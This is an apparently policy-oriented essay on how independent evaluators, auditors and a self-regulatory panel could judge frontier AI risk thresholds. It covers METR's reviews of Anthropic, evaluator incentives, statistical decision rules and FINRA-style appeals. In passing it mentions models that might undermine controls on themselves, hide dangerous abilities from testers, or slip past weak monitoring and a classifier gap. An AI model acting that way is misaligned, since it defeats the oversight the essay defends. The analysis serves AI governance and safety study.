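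For safeguards, the panel needs the results of attempts to break them and the logs of how they worked in practice. An expert who spends a week attacking a filter learns how well it works when it is on. In August, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that lasted eleven months, which no test of the classifier's design would have revealed. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse.

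### METR's October review

In its 186-page August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. It had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic gave three main reasons: the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), severe misalignment was unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did try to cause harm.

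Three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

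METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These reservations matter more than the agreement, and an outsider who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be more reassured than METR was. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet very capable, the finding may not hold for the next model. And a method that might report low risk whether or not the risk is low has the same defect as the lenient panel imagined earlier, even if the people using it are honest.

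Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers that they had lowered its assessment of the monitoring. A panel should always disclose at least this much, because withholding the unfavourable items can give the public too favourable a picture, even when secrecy is justified for each one.

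This was also the second time in 2026 that METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its case for it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 if it had had only the company's report to rely on. A panel that ruled before release would not have had the months of public use that helped persuade METR.

### Evaluators inside the companies

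In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to outsiders who can publish their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

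The closer access soon led to a disagreement about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The dispute seems to be about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97,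 and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was probably accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was, which is the fact a critic would most want to know.

METR published a longer study of the same subject that day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, at the equivalent of two and a half full-time positions, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

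Readers cannot check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other AI developers, which is a good reason but creates a problem for an industry body. The redacted items included estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic would not want OpenAI's or Google's engineers to read. Rivals on a panel would have to either rule without the best evidence or receive a competitor's secrets. Independent evaluators who see everything and report to the panel would avoid this, which is another reason to keep developers off the panels that judge particular models.

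OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. On 16 November it announced agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for agreeing the scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the scheme fell short of Altman's pledge.

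An agreed scope limits leaks and lets a small team finish something useful. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it could not access.

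Neither project would settle a dispute like the one over whether the Hugging Face prototype had reached the Critical cyber threshold. To do that, the assessors would need to follow the evidence into any relevant records, including ones the agreement didn't anticipate. Publication delays are also a bigger problem in a dispute than in research. OpenAI took under four weeks to review and release Astra, so a finding delayed by a month would have come after the release.

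Anthropic's wider access has limits too. Partway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic likens the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't cancel an examiner's work. An industry body could make access a condition of membership, so that a developer couldn't unilaterally narrow an assessment once it had begun.

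### What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies will presumably choose their own auditors, and in most industries the audited company also pays. A company can encourage leniency without asking for it, by rehiring auditors who write mild reports and dropping those who write harsh ones. Lenient auditors then get more of the work, and strict ones have to soften their reports or find other clients.

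An auditor can bias a result without stating anything false. AI testers might stop after ten attempts when the eleventh could have succeeded, accept the company's explanation for a missing log, or write "less than two" where "roughly two" would be more informative. Each decision is defensible, and the auditor may not notice that they all favor the company.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Under the ordinary system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but independent measurements found that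 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

On these figures, an auditor's clearance was weak evidence that a plant complied. Out of 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but the auditors reported only seven and cleared the other 93. Even if all seven were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 they cleared, or 56%. A clearance therefore reduced the chance that a plant was breaking the rule from 59% to 56% at best.

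The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system that made several changes at once. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated the readings at a random sample of plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate these re-checks showed them to be.

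Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between readings), and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

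The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them together. Random assignment might achieve little without re-checks, or the re-checks might account for most of the effect. Smokestack emissions are also much easier to measure than a model's ability to help a novice make a pathogen. But that difficulty makes it easier to shade the results, because an AI evaluator has many more defensible choices than someone reading a dial.

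### What an AI body could copy

The central pool is the simplest part to copy. Developers would pay a fee to the body, which would pay the evaluators regardless of their findings. If the developers set the pool's budget every year, evaluators might still worry about annoying the industry as a whole. Funding the pool several years ahead, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, would reduce that worry.

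Some evaluators already avoid developers' money. Donors fund METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for its study, only free tokens for using the company's models. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. Donor funding removes the ordinary reason to please a client, but METR still needs companies to give it access. It acknowledged in its November study that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An AI body would therefore have to take over both granting access and paying evaluators, since a developer that controls either one can favour lenient evaluators.

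Random assignment is harder when there are so few evaluators. Suppose six groups can test models at this level. If two specialise in the wrong subject and two have recently worked closely with the developer, only two remain in the draw. The body could still choose the evaluator itself and rotate the work. The main aim is to ensure that an evaluator does not lose its next job by writing a harsh report.

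METR's study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, two studies a year for each of a dozen developers would take 660 person-weeks, or roughly 14 people working 46 weeks each. That covers only one kind of threshold, and adding biology and cybersecurity at the same rate would raise the total to about 43 people. The industry has enough money to pay them, but they would be hard to find because many people who understand how developers train and test models already work for the developers or may want to.

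Personal ties are common in a field this small. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and he argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. Applying those rules strictly might leave almost nobody to do the work. A better approach for now would be to exclude people with close personal ties to those they would be assessing, disclose any other ties, and have a second team re-check the results.

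Re-checks may work better for AI than they did for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, and a second team can repeat a random sample of the tests with the same settings. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. Repeating a sample would take much less work than a whole assessment, so a small number of experts could cover more assessments.

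Repeating a test can catch a false or careless result, but not poor judgment about what the result means. To check evaluators' judgment, the body could have its engineers train a practice model to hide a dangerous ability, then see which evaluators find it. Such exercises would give some measure of how often each evaluator misses such abilities.

### Whether reputation is enough

Evaluators may reply that they have good reason not to slant results, because nobody would fund, hire or believe an evaluator known for doing so. METR's conduct supports this to some extent. It has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence and told readers about the redactions, even though it might lose access as a result. An organisation that cared only about staying on good terms with Anthropic would not have published the November review.

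But mistakes damage an evaluator's reputation only if someone discovers them. Most wrongly cleared models would probably not cause a visible disaster, and people would take that as a sign that the evaluator had been right. If one wrong clearance in 50 led to visible harm, an evaluator could issue ten wrong clearances and still have an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of them did.

It also matters whose good opinion an evaluator needs. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion study by the same economists, found that some Gujarat auditors did good work even under the old system. Their clients received fewer costly penalties from the regulator, and the better auditors seemed to earn more, though that estimate was imprecise. A good reputation was therefore worth something to certain clients, and some honest auditors survived, but the system as a whole still cleared most of the plants that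 were over the limit.

Reputation would work better if outsiders could see how accurate each evaluator had been. An AI body could publish how often re-checks confirmed each evaluator's results and how each performed on the practice models. At present, donors and the public have to judge evaluators largely by how independent they sound, and an evaluator that sounds harsh may still miss many problems.

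## Deciding when the evidence is unclear

Even a careful evaluator may give a panel results that support both sides. The panel must then choose whether to risk a miss (clearing a model that has crossed the threshold) or a false alarm (ruling against one that has not). Two honest panels can agree on what the evidence shows and still rule differently because they weigh these mistakes differently.

### An invented trial

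In this invented example, a developer's policy is that a model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles novices' success rate at a proxy task, a harmless laboratory procedure that takes some of the same skills as making a pathogen. In the trial, 12 of 40 novices (30%) succeed with the model and the internet, and 7 of another 40 (17.5%) succeed with the internet alone. The success rate with the model is about 1.7 times as high.

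That is less than double, but with so few successes, chance could have changed the ratio substantially. Statisticians usually measure this uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, because chance errors in the logarithm roughly follow a bell curve. The natural logarithm of 1.71 is 0.54. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/7 − 1/40), or about 0.42. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −0.28 to 1.36. Converted back to ratios, the interval is roughly 0.75 to 3.9, so the model might reduce novices' success rate by about a quarter or nearly quadruple it.

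To turn this into a chance of a crossing, the panel must also assume how likely each value of the log ratio was before the trial. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely. The true log ratio then follows a bell curve centred on 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.42. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 0.37 standard deviations above the centre. About 36% of the curve lies beyond that point, so the panel should put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at about 36%.

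Real trials leave similar doubts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty in that estimate follows a bell curve on the log scale, there is roughly a 14% chance that the models at least doubled the likelihood of success.

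The choice of proxy can matter more than the size of the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A panel using the invented threshold would find it easy to decide on the computer tasks but hard to decide on the laboratory tasks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant evidence of biological risk, but notes that they are not standardized.

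### Where to draw the line

Whether a 36% chance is high enough to rule "crossed" depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A cutoff of 50% is right only if the two are about equally bad. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. A ruling of "crossed" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. A ruling of "not crossed" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *pM*. The panel should rule "crossed" when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which happens when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*).

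Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a disease they have not confirmed. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives an equivalent rule for releasing AI models.

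Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 50. To minimize the expected loss, a panel should rule that a model has crossed the threshold if the chance that it has is above 1/51, or about 2%. A model with a 36% chance is far above that. But suppose the panel consists of developers, who bear all of the loss from a false alarm and only 2% of the loss from a miss, because most of the victims would be outside the industry. Their own loss from a miss is then also 1 unit, so if they considered only their own losses, they would rule against a model only if the chance was above 50%, and they would clear this one.

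The table applies both lines to other possible results of the invented trial. In each case, seven of the 40 novices without the model succeed.

| Successes with the model, out of 40 | Ratio | Chance of a crossing | Ruling with a 2% line | Ruling with a 50% line |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 7 | 1.0 | 8% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 12 | 1.7 | 36% | Crossed | Not crossed |
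| 16 | 2.3 | 63% | Crossed | Crossed |

With anywhere from five to 13 successes, the ruling depends on where the panel draws the line. Re-checking the evaluators' work would not reveal this, because the developers on the panel may have estimated the 36% accurately. They may sincerely consider 36% a modest risk because they spend their days thinking about the downsides of delay.

Fairly small changes in who bears the losses can reverse the ruling. If legal liability made developers bear 4% of the loss from a miss instead of 2%, their line would fall to 33% and they should rule "crossed". Developers may also bear only part of *F*, since customers lose too when a useful model arrives late. A rival that stood to gain from a false alarm would have a line near zero.

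The panel should therefore publish its estimated probability as well as its ruling, and someone other than the developers should decide how much risk is acceptable before the case arises. At present, developers largely decide this themselves. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, as summarised in *AI Act Documents*, signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and then determine whether their models meet them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to this kind of arrangement because it lets the developer, whose conduct is in question, decide which risks are tolerable when society should decide that.

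### Whether the rule asks too much

Nobody can say with confidence that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but the ruling in the invented case doesn't depend on that exact figure. At a 36% chance of a crossing, "crossed" is the better ruling whenever a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who put the figure at 5, 50 or 500 can all agree on that ruling.

Exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm matters more when the chance of a crossing is low, and that chance can depend on the prior. A sceptic might object that a flat prior gives too much weight to enormous effects. Suppose the panel had started out thinking that the model most likely made no difference, and had been 95% sure that the ratio was between one half and two. The same trial would then leave only about a 4% chance of a crossing. That is still above the 2% line, but a miss would have to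 be about 23 times as bad as a false alarm to justify ruling "crossed".

Another argument for caution applies when the downsides are hard to state. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a passage about a regulator choosing between an option with well-understood consequences and one whose consequences depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will make the less familiar option look better than it is. Holding back a model for a few months is usually the more familiar option, but it can also bring unpleasant surprises, for example if a less careful developer takes the lead.

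A more serious objection is that with a 2% line, a panel would rule "crossed" on almost every model, so outsiders would learn very little from its rulings. In the invented trial, even a model that made no difference to novices' success would leave an 8% chance that it had crossed the threshold. That chance would fall below 2% only if novices with the model did markedly worse than those without it, which would happen by luck about a quarter of the time with a harmless model.

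Larger trials would help, but they would have to be much larger. The invented trial would need about 540 people, 270 in each group, to give a truly harmless model a 95% chance of clearance at the 2% line. A model with a true ratio of 1.7 is also under the threshold, but the trial would need about 2,500 people to give it a 50% chance. A low line is therefore practical for models well below the threshold, but models just under it would need very large trials.

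Kaur finds the same problem in automated tests, where a clean result means that the model gave no harmful answers. Suppose a regulator initially considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The regulator would need a clean result on 915 prompts to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so half as often. Distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from half that rate would take 92,097 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

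More selective tests can achieve the same result with far fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Three independent failures by this team would satisfy the same regulator. A failure by a team that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or dangerous, would be much weaker evidence. The evaluator therefore has to know both success rates, which is another reason to build practice models with a known dangerous ability.

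### Who has to prove what

Assigning the burden of proof is another way of setting the threshold. A panel could require critics to show that a model is dangerous, require the company to show that it is safe, or treat the model as over the threshold whenever the panel cannot rule that out.

Amazon used a rule that required proof of danger. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some with help from an unreleased model and some without. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared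 both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan.

Only the radiological results met this standard. In the chemical part of the study, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as expert level or better, but the researchers found no material uplift. Amazon set its criteria in advance, and the correction guards against false alarms when a study makes dozens of comparisons.

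The invented trial would fail even a basic significance test, because a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five if the model had no effect. With a trial this small, that failure is weak reassurance. A panel that insisted on being 95% sure that a model had crossed the threshold would be treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

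Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should reverse their usual priorities and guard more against misses than false alarms, because misses do more harm in this field. They recommend trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Because strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, they also want researchers to report the uncorrected results alongside the corrected ones. A company that claims safety should have to pass an equivalence test, which checks whether the evidence limits the effect to a range agreed beforehand. The invented trial fails this test too, because its interval extends far beyond 2.

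The main argument for making the company prove safety is that the company has the information. An outside critic, for example, could not run the invented trial without access to a version of the model that rarely refuses. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this argument in several earlier proposals, including one for "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system meets a regulator's standards. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows a similar argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case, for reversing the burden of proof when the damage might be irreversible.

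Yet putting the burden of proof on the company works only if somebody can check what it submits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports an "affirmative safety" regime but says that governments would have to build the capacity to evaluate companies' claims. Cost is also a problem, because a large developer could pay for a trial of 540 people more easily than a small developer could. The pool that pays evaluators should therefore cover such trials too.

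Some of the precautionary rulings of 2025 and 2026 relied on the standard "cannot rule it out", which may be less strict than it sounds. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, because no trial can reduce to zero the chance that a model has crossed the threshold. In practice somebody decides when the remaining chance is small enough to ignore, and a company can change that cutoff without changing its written policy. The panel should set the cutoff as a number. It should also distinguish "we could not rule out a crossing" from "the model has crossed", because outsiders learn much more from the second finding, even though both may require the same safeguards.

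*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concludes that such studies should describe how AI helps people and should not aim for formal tests, partly because regulators did not yet need a single go-or-no-go answer. A panel ruling on a release does need one, but descriptive results can still improve its estimate. Hong and colleagues found that slightly fewer novices with AI completed the core sequence than novices without it, but those with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, which a panel counting only completions would have missed.

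### Safeguards while the question is open

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors do nothing below the lower threshold, treat the patient above the upper one, and run more tests in between. A panel could similarly impose temporary safeguards while it waits for better evidence.

Suppose the developer could limit detailed biology help to approved laboratories. If the model is under the threshold, this restriction causes a fifth of the loss of a full false alarm. If the model is over the threshold, it prevents 90% of the expected harm. With *F* at 1 and *M* at 50, the expected loss under the restriction is 0.2(1 − *p*) + 5*p*. This is lower than for the other options when *p*, the chance that the model is over the threshold, is between about 0.4% and 14%. The model that made no difference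 to novices has an 8% chance of being over, so the developer would release it with the restriction. The model with a 36% chance would need the full safeguards that the threshold requires, at least until a larger trial.

This answers much of the objection that a low line catches everything, because most doubtful models would face a limited burden. But it works only if the restriction prevents most of the harm, which the panel would have to test. If the restriction prevented only half, it would be the best choice only between about 0.8% and 3%.

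A temporary safeguard should stay in place until a new trial clears the model, and the panel should have a deadline to commission that trial and rule on it. The company would gain by delaying the trial if the safeguard lapsed on a fixed date, and without a deadline, rivals on the panel could stall, as they could with a default ruling. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar sequence, in which the company would upgrade its safeguards while running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need still stronger ones.

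The panel must also count every retest. By design, a model exactly at the threshold has about a 2% chance of clearing the 2% line in any one trial. If its developer could submit only the best of several results, the model's overall chance of clearing the line would grow with each extra trial. The panel should therefore register each trial before it starts and combine the results of all trials.

Retesting after a developer adds safeguards can also measure those safeguards instead of the model's underlying ability. After its radiological finding, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the criteria. The underlying ability might still be there. A panel should use new scenarios for such a retest, because a model may have learned to refuse only requests like those in its training.

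Large trials with people take months, and developers may release several models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate the relationship between benchmark scores and how much models help novices, then predicting the result for each new model. Researchers would run a new trial as a spot check or when the prediction passed a set level. This could save a lot of time when new models are similar to earlier ones. The predictions would be least reliable for a model with a new kind of ability, which is also when a dispute is most likely.

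### Why more members may not help

Adding people to a panel can make its decisions in close cases more reliable, but not if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each member is right 70% of the time. If three members make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, because all three are right 34% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no matter how many members there are.

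The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that a large enough majority of independent and fairly competent voters is almost certain to be right. But voting in secret is not enough to make people independent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods.

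Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that when jurors share one body of evidence, the jury's chance of being right can at best approach the chance that the evidence points the right way. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases and each panel member interprets it correctly five times in six. Each member is then right 70% of the time, as before. A panel of three would be right 76% of the time and a panel of 25 would be right 80% of the time, whereas 25 fully independent members would reach 98%. If a trial was misleading because its 80 novices were unusually lucky or unlucky, enlarging the panel would mostly make it more confident in the wrong answer.

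Panels of AI models have the same weakness, which matters because evaluators already use AI to search transcripts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten AI judges on pairs of answers and found their errors so correlated that the ten provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower figure for another panel.

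Members can share a standard of proof as well as the same evidence. If a dozen developers each bear 2% of the harm from a miss, all of them may vote to clear the model in the invented trial, and their unanimity would be weak evidence of whether it had crossed the threshold. A second trial by a different team, with a different proxy task, would improve the ruling more than having another dozen people read the results of the first.

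## Appeals from a self-regulator to a public agency and the courts

The procedure can also include a right to appeal to someone outside the panel. At FINRA, a broker gets two decisions inside the organisation before appealing to the SEC and the courts.

### One broker's case

In 2006 John Saad, who worked for a brokerage firm in Atlanta, claimed a little over $1,100 in expenses for a business trip he had not taken and a mobile phone he had bought for someone else. FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in 2007, and the case went through every stage.

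| Stage | Who decides | How closely they look | Result for Saad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing panel | A hearing officer and two people from the industry | Staff must show that the violation probably happened | Barred for life, 2008 |
| National Adjudicatory Council | Industry and outside members | Fresh review; may raise or lower the penalty | Upheld, 2009 |
| SEC | The commissioners | Fresh review; may cancel or reduce the penalty but not raise it | Upheld, 2010 |
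| Federal court of appeals | Three judges | Accept facts that substantial evidence supports; check the law and the reasoning | Sent back, 2013 |

In a *fresh review* (de novo review), the reviewer decides the matter again without deferring to the first ruling. The hearing panel adds the most facts because it questions witnesses. The council can correct the panel's errors, but FINRA runs both, so their agreement should not much reassure an outsider who distrusts FINRA. The SEC is the first decision-maker outside FINRA. The judges are the most independent, but they do not overturn a finding just because they would have reached a different one, so a reasonable mistake about the facts can survive.

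The judges returned Saad's case because the SEC had ignored points in his favour, including that his employer had fired him before regulators found out. FINRA and the SEC reconsidered and kept the bar. The court sent the case back again in 2017 on a different question, then upheld the bar in 2020, 13 years after the complaint. The appeals improved the reasons given for the penalty but did not change it. Even the first round, from the complaint to the SEC's decision, took about three years.

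Appeals can also change the result. In 2011 the brokerage firm Charles Schwab added a clause to its customer agreements that stopped customers from joining class actions. FINRA's staff filed a complaint in February 2012. A year later the hearing panel found that the clause broke FINRA's rules but that federal arbitration law prevented FINRA from enforcing them. The staff appealed, and in April 2014 FINRA's board reversed the panel. Schwab, which had by then dropped the clause, agreed to pay $500,000.

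The reversal was possible because FINRA lets its own staff appeal a ruling that favours a firm. The ruling would not have reached the SEC on appeal, because a firm that wins has no penalty to appeal. The SEC would have to bring its own case to correct a lenient ruling.

### The limit on private power

Federal law requires brokers to obey FINRA, so the Constitution limits what FINRA may do. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, the government may not give a private body government power without supervising how the body uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest producers help set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. In 1940 it upheld a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission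 could approve, reject or change them.

In 2022, FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, over its fees and its handling of customer accounts, and ordered it to stop those practices. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. During the suit, FINRA accused Alpine of breaching the order and started an expedited process to expel it, according to WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*.

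In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to seek review had run out. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, expulsion differs from other penalties because the firm has to close its securities business, and a later win at the SEC cannot undo that. Two of the three judges thought a fresh SEC review afterwards was usually enough for most other penalties. The third, Judge Walker, would have struck down FINRA's activities wholesale, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*.

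The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's challenge on 2 June 2025. Shumaker's *The Supreme Court Declines to Address Challenges to FINRA Enforcement Proceedings* reports that FINRA proposed a rule change the same day to head off similar challenges. FINRA therefore keeps its structure for now, but its expulsions have to wait for SEC review.

Horse racing has produced a sharper conflict. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private body that polices doping and track safety. Congress modelled it on the securities regulators and put it under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in June for the third time that the arrangement was unconstitutional. After the first ruling, in 2022, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the Authority's rules, so the court now objects to the Authority's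 enforcement powers. The Authority can investigate, fine and sue without asking the FTC. Its penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or one of its judges suspends them, and the court thought some people would settle before any review.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld the same law in December 2025. The court relied on the FTC's power to review penalties afresh and to tighten the rules, for example by requiring the Authority to get permission before it brings a case. Petitions in cases on both sides of the split were still pending at the Supreme Court in early September 2026.

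### Could an AI self-regulator survive?

Some lawyers think these cases rule out a FINRA for AI. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, relies on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law but were not appointed that way, so Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the Appointments Clause argument in court.

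The argument has not succeeded yet. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on it in Alpine's case. Gulf Coast Racing has asked the Supreme Court whether Congress could avoid the clause by using a corporation set up only weeks before the law passed. Supreme Court Report, a forecasting website, gave that petition a 28% chance of being granted.

The federal government replies that an agency can cure the defect by approving the self-regulator's rules and reviewing its penalties. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, point out that the racing Authority's rules need the FTC's approval, and that the FTC can decide any penalty afresh and take new evidence. In their example, a jockey is accused of using the whip too often, and the Authority watches a video of the race. If the jockey appeals, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so in practice the Authority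 has only made a recommendation.

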